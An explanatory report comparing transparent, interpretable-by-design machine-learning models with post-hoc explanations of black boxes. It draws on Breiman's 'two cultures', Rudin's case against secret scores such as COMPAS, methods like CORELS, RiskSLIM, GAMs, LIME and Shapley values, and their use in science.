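# Interpretable-by-design models and post-hoc explanation of black boxes in science

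## Transparent models, black boxes and explanations after the fact

Scientists, doctors, banks and courts use computer models that learn from past data to predict things such as whether a compound is toxic, whether a patient will survive or how much ozone tomorrow's air will hold. Some of these models are short enough for a person to read, but others contain thousands or millions of numbers, and nobody can follow how they turn an input into an answer. People who need to understand the predictions can build a readable model, or train an unreadable one and apply a second method afterwards to explain it. "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (Breiman, 2001) set out this choice in terms that researchers still dispute.

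### Models, black boxes and explanations

A model is a function that takes measurements as input and returns a prediction. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, the physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) write it as f_θ(x), where x is the input and θ is the set of parameters, the function's adjustable numbers. Training, or fitting, means choosing θ so that the predictions agree with existing measurements. By this definition, Newton's law of gravity is a model with one parameter to fit, and the physicists hold that a neural network differs from it only in size. A neural network connects many small units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result. The weights are the parameters, and a commercial network can have billions.

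In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) distinguishes two reasons a model can be a "black box". It may be too complicated for anyone to comprehend, or its owner may keep it secret. If a complicated model is public, outsiders at least know which variables it uses and what form the function takes. If a model is secret, they may be unable even to run it on their own cases, however short the formula. COMPAS, a commercial score used in US bail and parole decisions, is a black box because its owner does not publish the formula, and Rudin cites evidence that the formula is not complicated. Owners who want to keep a model secret also have a reason to make it more complicated, since a very short formula is easy to reverse-engineer.

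A transparent model, or model interpretable by design, is constrained in form so that people can follow how it computes its output. The constraint might be sparsity (few variables, terms or rules), a law of physics, or a requirement that the predicted risk never falls as some variable rises. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, build the constraint into training by adding a penalty to the average error that training ordinarily minimises. The penalty grows as the model gets harder to read, for instance with the number of end points in a decision tree. It is multiplied by a constant, C, which sets how much error the user will accept for a simpler model.

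A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model, produced by a separate method. Often it is a simpler model that imitates the original. It can also be a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction, or a map of the parts of an image that mattered. The explanation may not match what the model computes, and the degree to which it does is called faithfulness. Transparent models avoid this problem because a person can directly read the model that makes the prediction.

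Authors use "interpretable" and "explainable" in conflicting ways. Rudin calls a model "interpretable" if people can read it as it stands and keeps "explainable" for black boxes with an explanation attached. For Gambhir and colleagues, interpretability concerns a model's structure and explainability concerns its scientific content, and a modeller can build in either one or look for it after training. *AI4X Roadmap* (Dale, Kazeev and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI across the sciences, puts transparent models under "explainable AI", while Rudin and colleagues insist that they do not belong there. The rest of this report uses "transparent model" and "post-hoc explanation" as defined above, whichever words a cited author prefers.

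### One task, three models

Suppose a student hangs a weight on strings between 10 centimetres and 2 metres long, times one swing there and back at each length, and wants to predict that time (the period) from the length.

A small neural network for the job might have one layer of 20 units. Each unit has an input weight, an offset and an output weight, and the final sum has one more offset, for a total of 61 parameters. With enough timings, the network will match the periods closely across the range, but none of its parameters stands for anything in the physics. A feature attribution would assign the output entirely to the length, which is correct but doesn't help the student, because length is the only input here. The student can still plot the output against the length and see a curve that rises and gradually flattens, but with thirty inputs no single plot would show the whole function.

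A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions that lead to a prediction. Here the first question could be whether the string is shorter than 1 metre. The second would then be whether it is shorter than 0.5 metres, if the first answer was yes, or 1.5 metres, if it was no. The tree predicts the average period in each of the four resulting groups. For lengths spread evenly over the range, these averages are 1.08, 1.73, 2.24 and 2.65 seconds, from the shortest strings to the longest. The student can work out any prediction by hand and can see that longer strings swing more slowly. The tree's faults are just as easy to see, since strings of 49 and 51 centimetres get predictions 0.65 seconds apart when the real difference is about 0.03 seconds.

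For small swings, the formula is T = 2π√(L/g), where T is the period, L is the length and g, about 9.81 metres per second squared, is the acceleration due to gravity. The student can tell from its form that a string four times as long takes twice as long to swing. The formula also works outside the measured range. For a 4-metre string it gives 4.01 seconds, while the tree still returns 2.65 and the network's output depends on chance details of its training. A student who knows some mechanics can also use the fitted constant to measure gravity. That step needs knowledge from outside the data, because timings from one laboratory fit T = 2.01√L, which doesn't include g, equally well.

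### What the model is for

The tree and the formula are both transparent but serve different purposes. Much of the disagreement over transparency arises because people want different things from a model.

Good predictions are sometimes enough. In a comment printed with Breiman's paper, the statistician Bradley Efron gave the example of a post office, which can use any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly. If only predictions were needed for the pendulum, the network would do very well, as long as the string was not replaced with a longer one.

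Other users want to check whether the model gets its answers in a way that will hold up in new conditions. Rudin and colleagues describe models that predict the right answer for the wrong reason and then fail in practice. This is known as the "Clever Hans" phenomenon, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner. A check of this kind can succeed by showing that the model is bad.

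A readable model does not by itself support a claim about how nature works. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that past crimes help to predict future ones without causing them, so a model of reoffending can be readable and have no causal meaning. In genetics, by contrast, researchers may want to know only the cause. The statistician David Cox, another of Breiman's commentators, asked what would happen to cancer rates in the United States if doctors cut their use of X-rays by a tenth. The available data come from a country where doctors had not done so, and Cox thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

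Researchers can easily move from using post-hoc explanations to understand a model to using them to understand the world. Rudin notes that "explanation" in this literature means an account of how a model works, whereas the word ordinarily suggests an account of how the world works. Dale and colleagues want explanations both to confirm what scientists know and to help them discover what they do not. They warn that an inaccurate or unstable explanation can produce false knowledge instead, and that researchers often assume the output of explanation methods is correct without testing it.

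### Tabular data and noisy problems

Whether a readable model can compete with a black box depends heavily on the data. In tabular data, each column means something by itself, such as age, temperature or number of past strokes, so a short rule about age and blood pressure makes sense to a doctor. Rudin and colleagues contrast tabular data with raw data such as images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word is of little use alone. A short rule about three pixels would therefore make sense to nobody.

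The other distinction is whether the problem is noisy, meaning that the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. Two patients with identical records may fare differently, and two days with the same weather readings may be followed by different ozone levels. Rudin's example of a problem without noise is recognising a chair in a picture, because the right answer for a given picture never changes. As Breiman put it, much of what people call noise is the effect of unmeasured variables. The two distinctions are separate. The pendulum timings are tabular and almost free of noise, but they would become noisy if the student let some swings go very wide without recording the angle, since wide swings take longer.

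### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman began as an academic probabilist, left to spend thirteen years as a consultant, and joined the statistics department at Berkeley in 1980. The consulting problems were mostly about prediction. In one, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to predict Los Angeles ozone levels 12 hours ahead from more than 450 weather variables, but the linear regressions of the day failed because they gave too many false alarms. In another, Breiman built a decision tree from 1,500 yes-or-no questions about a compound's mass spectrum, which is a chart of the weights of its fragments. The tree detected chlorine with 95% accuracy. On returning to academia, Breiman found that the journals hardly discussed such work. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, recalls that the gap between statisticians and computer scientists bothered Breiman a lot.

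Breiman's 2001 paper describes nature as a box that turns inputs into outcomes. Statisticians in the data modelling culture, 98% of the field by his estimate, assume a form for the inside of the box, typically a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. They estimate the weights and read them as facts about the world. Those in the algorithmic culture treat the inside as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on data held back from training.

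Breiman objected to data models because their conclusions describe the model's mechanism and may be wrong if the model imitates nature badly. Standard tests of fit did little to detect such models. In a simulated problem with seven variables, they did not reject a linear model until the true relation was extremely nonlinear.

The complaint applied even to models that fit well, because many different models can fit equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident. With 30 candidate variables there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear equation, and many of the resulting equations will usually have errors within 1% of the best. Breiman printed three imaginary ones that shared a single variable between them, so each implied a different set of important variables. Decision trees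 had the same problem: removing 2 or 3% of the data at random could produce quite a different tree with almost the same error. A small neural network, trained 100 times from different random starting weights, reached 32 distinct solutions of about equal accuracy. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), a comment on Breiman's paper, describes the effect in modern terms as models with indistinguishable accuracy on held-out data that process the data in substantially different ways.

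Breiman's other claim became the centre of the dispute. Accuracy and simplicity, the paper holds, are in conflict, and Breiman named this the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler accounts are better. The evidence was a contest between single decision trees and random forests. A random forest grows a hundred or so trees, with some randomness in how it builds each one, and lets them vote. Breiman graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability. These are the error rates on held-out data for six of the ten data sets:

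| Data set | Single tree (% wrong) | Random forest (% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Satellite | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |

The forest was more accurate every time, but by very different amounts. On diabetes, a noisy medical problem, it was about one percentage point more accurate. On digits and letters, where the image nearly determines the answer, it cut errors by well over half. Breast cancer does not fit this pattern, since the forest halved the errors there too.

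To resolve the dilemma, Breiman proposed aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works. The main demonstration used records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 variables each. Predicting that every patient would survive would be wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard data model that turns a weighted sum into a probability, was wrong 17.4% of the time. A random forest was wrong 12.3% of the time, making about eight fewer errors than the regression. Breiman then scrambled the values of one variable at a time and recorded how much worse the forest's predictions became. This early form of post-hoc explanation picked out variables 12 and 17, which could nearly replace each other as predictors, whereas the regression's weights had pointed to variables 7 and 11.

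The black box helped to find a better simple model, which complicates the dilemma. A logistic regression on variable 12 alone was wrong 15.7% of the time, less often than the regression on all 19 variables, and closed about a third of the accuracy gap between that regression and the forest.

The commentators were divided. Efron objected that the whole point of science is to open black boxes and understand their insides. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at the company Fair, Isaac, denied that the conflict was general. He had built a scorecard that added up points for 27 characteristics of a borrower, and it slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. The scorecard was a form of generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per variable so that a person can plot and read each curve. Breiman answered that Fair, Isaac was an exception.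 He described a money management firm that picked stocks with large neural networks, fitted decision trees to the networks' inputs and outputs, and showed the trees to its clients. "Keeps them happy!" the head of the group had explained. Nearly 25 years later, Rudin sides with Hoadley, arguing that Breiman had counted only linear models and poorly optimised trees as simple.

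## The case for transparent models

Hoadley was defending one scorecard in one industry, while Rudin argues more generally that where a prediction can seriously harm someone, people should use a model they can read instead of attaching explanations to one they can't. She has worked on health care, criminal justice, energy and lending, and reports that she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. Her case assumes that an equally accurate transparent model often exists, because noisy data tend to allow many good models and some of them will be simple. The rest of her argument concerns what people lose when they rely on an explanation.

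### Why explanations fall short

A black box can be explained with a simpler, transparent model that imitates it. If the simpler model gives the same output as the black box for every input, it can replace the black box. Otherwise, it is wrong about the black box wherever their outputs differ. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. Rudin argues that users who cannot tell which cases those are have no good reason to trust the explanation or the black box.

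This argument is weaker than it seems on its own, because anyone who can run both models can compare their outputs in a given case and discard the explanation when they differ. The more serious problem is that the explanation g can match the output of the model f and still use different variables. Most models of reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied, so an explanation could reproduce such a model's predictions fairly well with a rule about race. A defendant given that explanation would be misled about how the model works.

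Rudin believes that this happened with COMPAS, the secret bail and parole score. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. It concluded that being African American raised a person's score even after allowing for criminal history and sex. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to recover part of the real formula. According to the owner's documentation, the score is a weighted sum of the defendant's age, the age at first arrest and several subscales, which combine answers to a questionnaire. Only the two ages can lower it. People with no earlier record should therefore have the lowest scores for their age, and those lowest scores should form a straight line when plotted against age, but they formed a curve. After subtracting the curve, the researchers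 could account for the scores without race, apart from its correlation with age and criminal history. Their reconstruction also rests on assumptions, and only the owner could confirm it.

Other explanations leave out too much to be useful. Saliency maps, for example, mark the parts of an image that mattered to a model's classification. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a husky, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Readers can't see this problem when researchers print only the map for the correct label.

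### Checking a model and adding outside facts

Users often know things that are not in the database. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and judges are instructed to weigh that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. If they had the formula, they could see that seriousness was missing and decide how much to adjust the risk.

A transparent model would also let people check the arithmetic. Rudin counts more than 130 inputs to COMPAS, which staff type in from a survey. If staff got each entry wrong 1% of the time, independently, the chance that all 130 were right would be 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27%, so about 73% of forms would contain at least one error.

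The company that owns COMPAS disputes the number of inputs. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a 2018 article that also counted 137 inputs, puts the true number for the risk assessment at six and describes most of the others as measures of a defendant's needs. The documentation that Rudin, Wang and Coker examined points to about 28 for each score: two ages and 26 questionnaire items. These figures may be compatible, if equivant counts each subscale as one input. The choice makes a large difference to the example:

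| Number of inputs | Forms with at least one error |
|---|---|
| 130 (Rudin's count) | 73% |
| 28 (from the documentation) | 25% |
| 6 (equivant's count) | 6% |
| 3 (age, sex and prior offences) | 3% |

Many of these errors would be too small to change a decision. Simple, transparent scores can also go wrong. Rudin, Wang and Coker mention one that led to the release of a dangerous person, who committed a murder while on bail. But a defendant who has the formula can recalculate the score. Secret scores are hard to check even when they look suspicious. The same researchers found people in Broward County with long criminal histories and low COMPAS scores, and could not tell whether these were mistakes.

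A flaw in the data can be worse than a typing error because it affects every prediction. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine and was not a sign of anything in the patient's lungs. Rudin thinks a transparent model would have exposed this, but concedes that a post-hoc explanation would have too.

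### The New York power grid

Rudin came to these views through a project on New York City's electricity supply. The power company, Con Edison, wanted to predict which manholes would catch fire, explode or smoke, usually because the insulation on old cables had broken down. Rudin, Waltz and colleagues describe the project's records in *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid*. At least 5% of the low-voltage cables in Manhattan dated from before 1930. The main evidence about past trouble was a mass of tickets, shorthand notes that dispatchers typed when someone reported a problem. The tickets also had a code for the type of trouble, but the free text was a much more reliable guide to how serious an event had been.

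On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms the team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. The larger gains came from reading the results, finding problems with the data, and reprocessing the data. To help with this, the team built a "report card" that showed the records for any manhole and the reasons for its rank. A case study of a single manhole had previously taken days. *Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009) describes uses for the tool such as removing outliers and variables that only appeared to be predictive.

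The team then ranked all 27,212 manholes in the Bronx without seeing any data from 2009. The top tenth of the list contained 8 of the 18 manholes that had a serious event that year, whereas a random tenth would contain about two. Eighteen events are too few to measure the ranking's accuracy precisely, but the engineers had doubted that anyone could predict such events at all.

Rudin concludes that transparency can increase accuracy, because people who understand a model can improve the data behind it. The grid project is one case that supports this, but no second team tried a black box on the same records, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on transparent models and how much on careful people with a good report card. The grid team also expected the choice of algorithm to matter more once companies collected cleaner data automatically.

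### COMPAS and a three-rule list

In the COMPAS case there is a direct comparison. An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produced this model from the Broward County data, to predict whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
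- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and false alarms in that county. A judge could memorise the list, but it gives only a yes or no, while COMPAS gives a score from 1 to 10. The list is therefore less useful to a judge who wants to separate moderate risks from high ones.

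equivant made two objections to the 2018 article, which had matched COMPAS with a scale based on two questions. The company suspected that the researchers had built and tested the scale on the same sample, which would flatter it. It also took the equal accuracy as confirmation that COMPAS works well. The worry about testing is reasonable for any result from one county, although Rudin, Wang and Coker cite studies on several data sets in which transparent models did as well as black boxes. The other objection does not help the company much. If two questions predict as well as COMPAS, a court has little reason to pay for a secret formula.

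The case for transparent models is stronger against secrecy than against complexity. Experts designed COMPAS by hand from surveys and theory, and Rudin notes that it would probably count as a transparent model if its owner published it. Comparing it with a three-rule model therefore shows that a court can do without COMPAS, but not that three rules can replace a large neural network. COMPAS is still in use despite the criticism, and *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* tests its predictions at a New Mexico jail that last validated it in 2020.

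### Incentives, policy and objections

A company that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin considers this the main obstacle to transparent models and thinks only policy can remove it. The seller also suffers little when a prediction is wrong. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air-quality readings from the company BreezoMeter. Its proprietary model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars, and outsiders could not find out why.

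Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box whenever a transparent model performs equally well. Rudin admits that too broad a ban could drive companies away from problems where they could help. A weaker version would allow black boxes but require organisations to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task. Public bodies or charities could pay the developer of a transparent model a lump sum and release the model to everyone. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, want transparent models to be the default for many high-stakes decisions. They make exceptions where a black box is 100% accurate, where nobody needs a reason, and where building a transparent model is impractical.

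All of these rules depend on how hard someone looks for a transparent model. A seller could carelessly fit a single decision tree and report that transparency lowers accuracy by ten points. Rudin describes a similar problem in research, where journals favour large improvements and authors have reason to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. She hopes the risk of public criticism would keep sellers honest, but a regulator would probably need to let outsiders build models with the same data.

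Model owners argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin answers that a good score should reward real improvement, so that people who raise their credit rating also become better borrowers. This answer works when the inputs cause the outcome, but less well when they are only correlated with it, because people could then change an input without changing their behaviour. Rudin would say that such a score was badly designed.

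Counterfactual explanations tell people what would have changed a decision, for example that they would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. Some critics think this is enough, and it lets the model's owner keep the formula private. But several different changes may each be enough to get the loan, and the lender does not know which is easiest for a particular applicant. One applicant would find it easier to pay off $5,000 of debt, another to find a job that pays $500 more a week.

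Others value black boxes because they seem to find patterns that people miss. Rudin replies that if a pattern is strong enough to improve the predictions, a transparent model might also find it, provided the modeller has allowed for that kind of pattern. Doing so can take a lot of skill and computing time, but she argues that in high-stakes work it is worth the effort to avoid a flawed decision.

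### Fitting rule lists and trees

The CORELS list looks like something a person wrote from experience, but a computer searched for it. The search looks for the model f with the smallest value of

error(f) + λ × size(f)

where error(f) is the fraction of training cases that f gets wrong and size(f) is the number of rules in a list or of leaves (end points) in a tree. The constant λ does the job of C in the general penalty described earlier: it is the price of each rule or leaf. If λ is 0.01, a new leaf must cut the error by more than one percentage point to be worth adding. Suppose a tree with four leaves is wrong 30% of the time, for a total of 0.34. A fifth leaf that cuts the error to 29.5% brings the total to 0.345, so the search rejects it. A leaf that cuts the error to 28% brings the total to 0.33 and is worth keeping.

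Rudin estimates that a laptop might need until the end of the universe to try every possible list, even for a fairly small data set. CORELS avoids this by proving that whole groups of lists cannot beat the best one found so far. If the best total so far is 0.34, a list of 34 or more rules cannot beat it even with no errors, because the penalty alone is at least 0.34. Any errors made by a list's opening rules also remain in every longer list that starts with the same rules. If those errors plus the penalty already exceed the best total, the program can discard all of the longer lists at once. These shortcuts let CORELS find the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute. That list is best for the training data, the chosen λ and the available conditions, but it is not guaranteed to be best for new defendants.

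Older methods such as CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Breiman and three co-authors published in 1984, are greedy instead. CART chooses the question that best separates the cases now, then does the same within each group, and never reconsiders an earlier choice. For example, a chemical reaction might work when temperature and acidity are both high or both low, and fail otherwise, with the four combinations equally common. A question about temperature alone leaves two groups in which the reaction works half the time, as does a question about acidity alone. Since neither question improves the separation, a greedy method may begin with an irrelevant variable that happens to look useful in the sample. A search that scores whole trees will find the tree with four leaves and no errors.

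Rudin says that greedy methods might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. In the 2024 paper, Rudin and colleagues report that CART rarely produced a tree close to the best available, even when researchers ran it many times on different parts of the data. In one of their examples, a newer algorithm, GOSDT, took about eight seconds to find a seven-leaf tree for predicting loan defaults. This tree was right about 72% of the time, roughly the same as boosted trees, a black box that adds up many small trees, each fitted to correct the ones before it. One version of GOSDT saves time by considering only the questions that proved useful in boosted trees.

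This is why Rudin complains that Breiman judged simple models by poorly optimised trees. But optimisers don't always produce better trees, and Rudin notes that CART often matched or beat one company's optimised trees in results from 2017.

### Scorecards

A scorecard gives whole-number points for a few facts and converts the total into a risk. Doctors have designed hundreds by hand. An algorithm called RiskSLIM produced one that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It gives a point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for any arrest under a local ordinance and one for being aged 18 to 24 at release. It subtracts a point for being aged 40 or over. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50%, 2 means 73.1% and 3 means 88.1%. These risks follow the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(1−s)), where s is the total. A 22-year-old with two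 prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2 and so has a predicted risk of 73.1%.

RiskSLIM chooses the points by minimising the average of log(1 + e^(−ys)), plus λ times the number of facts that receive nonzero points. The variable s is a person's total on the card, and y is +1 if the person was later arrested and −1 if not. The average is small when people who were later arrested have high totals and the rest have low totals. Each fact can receive a whole number of points from −10 to 10, so 20 candidate facts allow 21²⁰ (about 3 × 10²⁶) possible cards.

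Fitting an ordinary logistic regression and rounding its weights is easier, but tends to produce inaccurate cards. Five facts with weights of 0.4 would all round to zero, although together they add 2 to the total. RiskSLIM instead approximates the curved error function with straight lines, which are easier to minimise, and adds more lines as it gets closer to a whole-number solution. It can find the best card, or nearly the best, within minutes for a moderate number of variables. One doctor who worked with Rudin had spent months adding, dropping and rounding variables by hand.

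Hospitals use cards of this kind. AIhub's *#AAAI2022 invited talk* (2022) describes 2HELPS2B, a card that helps doctors predict seizures in critically ill patients from recordings of brain activity. Its name is a reminder of what to count, so a doctor who knows it can work out the score from memory.

### Generalized additive models

A scorecard allows only a few jumps in risk, whereas a GAM can give each variable a full curve. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the formula is

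log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

where β₀ is a constant and each f is one variable's curve. The curve for age, for example, shows how much any age adds to or subtracts from the total, whatever the other variables are.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning @ Duke*, Rudin builds the curves from steps. Each step adds a fixed amount once the variable passes some threshold. A penalty on the number of steps removes most of them, and a variable that loses all its steps drops out of the model. In the 2024 paper, an algorithm called FastSparse built an 11-variable model of loan defaults this way in about three seconds. The model was right 72.3% of the time, about as often as the tree with seven leaves.

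A boosted GAM builds a curve for each variable from many small trees. All the curves start flat. The algorithm takes one variable, fits a small tree to the remaining errors using only that variable, and adds a fraction of the result to the variable's curve. It then does the same for the next variable, and cycles through all the variables many times. Because each tree uses only one variable, the trees for each variable add up to a single curve. In ordinary boosting, one tree can split on age and then on blood pressure, so a set of plots with one variable each can't show the whole model.

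A GAM ignores interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. In the chemical reaction example, no sum of a temperature curve and an acidity curve can get all four groups right. Modellers can add a term f₁₂(x₁, x₂) for a chosen pair of variables and plot it as a coloured grid. In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues suggest GAMs for continuous measurements whose interactions involve at most two variables, and trees for categorical variables that interact in more complicated ways.

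One of Rudin's favourite examples is also an additive model. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and others instead submitted a transparent model made of several small scores, each covering one aspect of credit history. It was as accurate as the black boxes, and FICO gave it a prize.

### Transparent models for images

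None of these methods suits photographs or other raw data. For images, researchers have instead tried to make part of a neural network readable.

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. During training, it selects typical pieces for each class, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, it measures how closely some part of the picture resembles each piece, computes a weighted sum of the similarities for each class, and chooses the class with the highest total. A user can see the matching pieces side by side, and they are the ones the network used. Rudin reports that these networks were harder to train than ordinary ones but approximately as accurate. But the network learns its own measure of similarity, so a user can see that two pieces match without knowing why.

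A concept-bottleneck network for identifying birds first predicts concepts that people have named, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. If it mistakes a brown wing for a grey one, a birdwatcher can correct the colour and see whether the predicted species changes. Someone has to choose the concepts and label them in the training images. The step from pixels to concepts is still a black box, so the network is only partly transparent, and its readable part can also mislead.

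### From courts and hospitals to science

Rudin's points about checking data largely apply to science. The manhole records resembled old field notes or museum catalogues, and an instrument can leave a trace in a data set just as the portable X-ray machine did. Researchers also know many relevant facts that aren't in the data, such as that a sensor drifted last week or that the output must obey a certain law. The argument about unfaithful explanations also applies, because such explanations risk producing false knowledge.

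The arguments about fairness mostly do not apply to science, because nobody is owed a reason for a prediction about a molecule the way a defendant is owed one for a court's decision. Secrecy matters less when researchers publish their models, and typing errors matter less when instruments record the data. Scientists can also catch mistakes in a way courts cannot, by testing a model's predictions. In the 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues say that people probably do not need a transparent model when they can verify the output afterwards. A laboratory can do this if it uses a black box to pick a hundred promising compounds and then tests them all.

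The argument from noise applies to only some scientific problems. It may hold in ecology or medicine, where outcomes are often noisy. But many scientists train a model as a fast substitute for a physics simulation that always gives the same output for the same input. According to the 2024 paper, there may be very few good models when a complicated function produces the outcomes without noise, and simpler models can be expected to be less accurate when they approximate a function that is already fixed. A simple law may still exist there, but the argument from noise gives no reason to expect one.

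Scientists also have to be more careful about choosing between models that fit equally well. For a purely predictive task, Rudin sees having a choice as an advantage, because experts can pick the decision tree they find easiest to use. A hospital loses nothing by picking the more convenient of two equally accurate scorecards, but a biologist who picks between two equally accurate lists of genes this way has not learned which genes matter.

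## The case for explaining black boxes after training

The scientific case for post-hoc explanation starts with laboratories that can test a model's suggestions and so have less need to understand the model itself. As Rudin accepts, a transparent model can find only the kinds of pattern its builder allowed for. That is enough when researchers have some idea what to look for, but in new research they often don't. A flexible model such as a neural network can pick up a pattern nobody thought to specify, and an explanation can then show researchers roughly where to look.

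Defenders add that the explanation only has to suggest a hypothesis, which researchers then test by other means, such as a proof, an experiment or new data. If the hypothesis passes, the evidence for it comes from the test, so it no longer matters how faithfully the explanation described the model. If the explanation was misleading, the researchers have lost some time. This defence requires that the test be quick and inexpensive enough to repeat after several false leads, and that it not reuse the data that suggested the hypothesis.

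### How the main methods work

A very small function can stand in for the black box, so that every step can be done by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂

At the point (1, 1) the output is 3. The last term is an interaction, and the methods differ mostly in how they treat it.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) builds a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box near one case. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case and runs the black box on each. Copies of an image have patches hidden, and copies of a text have words missing. LIME then fits a short linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. If the copies lie evenly around (1, 1), the surrogate here is 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1. At (1.1, 1.1) it gives 3.4, close to the true output of 3.41, but at (0, 0) it gives −1, while the true output is 0. The user has to decide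 how far from the case the copies may lie, and a different choice can give a different explanation.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the inputs are the players and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for this case and its output at some baseline. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

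where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The function v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest stay at the baseline. The formula amounts to switching the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, recording how much each adds, and averaging over all possible orders.

With a baseline of (0, 0), switching x₁ first adds 1 to the output, and then switching x₂ adds 2. In the other order the amounts swap, so each input gets an average of 1.5. These shares add up to 3, the whole difference from the baseline, with the interaction split equally. The shares depend heavily on the baseline. Measured from (0, 1), x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets nothing, because x₂ never changes. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, so SHAP, the usual software for tabular data, relies on approximations or on shortcuts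 for particular kinds of model.

Gradient saliency measures how quickly the output changes when one input changes slightly. The derivative of f with respect to x₁ is 1 + x₂, which equals 2 at (1, 1), and the derivative with respect to x₂ is also 2 there. Computing this derivative for every pixel of an image produces a saliency map.

The gradient (2) and the Shapley value (1.5) are both correct here. The gradient describes a small step away from (1, 1), while the Shapley value describes the whole change from the baseline. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, argue that this is why no single method is best, and that people should examine a complicated model with several complementary methods.

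Partial dependence describes the model's behaviour across a whole data set. To plot it for x₁, the analyst sets x₁ to one value in every row, leaves the other columns unchanged, averages the outputs, and repeats this for other values of x₁. If x₂ is 0 in half the rows and 1 in the other half, the result is the line 1.5x₁ + 0.5, which rises from 0.5 to 2 as x₁ goes from 0 to 1. Correlated inputs cause a problem because the averages can include combinations that never occur in the data, such as (1, 0) when x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Conditional partial dependence averages only over rows that have the chosen value of x₁, and in this example it rises from 0 to 3.

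A counterfactual explanation is found by searching for the smallest change to a case that would change the result. Suppose a chemist wants the output to fall from 3 to 2. Lowering either input from 1 to 0.5 is enough, and so is lowering both to about 0.73. Which change is smaller depends on the measure, which someone has to choose. Changing one input is smaller if the chemist adds up the changes to each input (0.5 against 0.54), but changing both is smaller in straight-line distance (0.38 against 0.5).

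### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however someone moves the loop without cutting it. Some invariants describe the geometry of the space around the knot. Others, such as a whole number called the signature, come from algebra. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team from DeepMind, Oxford and Sydney looked for a relation between the two kinds.

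The team computed invariants for about 2.7 million knots and trained a neural network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric measurements. On knots held back from training, the network was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and was never off by more than 2. This suggested that the signature was related to the geometric measurements, but didn't show how.

To find out, the team used a version of gradient saliency. They took the derivative of the network's error with respect to each measurement and averaged its absolute value over the data. The three measurements with the largest averages were the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ and a length λ, which together describe the shape of a surface around the knot. A new network given only these three did as well as the first.

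The mathematicians then considered what the three numbers meant geometrically and combined them into what they named the natural slope, the real part of λ/μ. The signature was roughly half the slope. A linear model with the slope as its only input matched the network's 78% accuracy, so the slope captured everything the network had learned.

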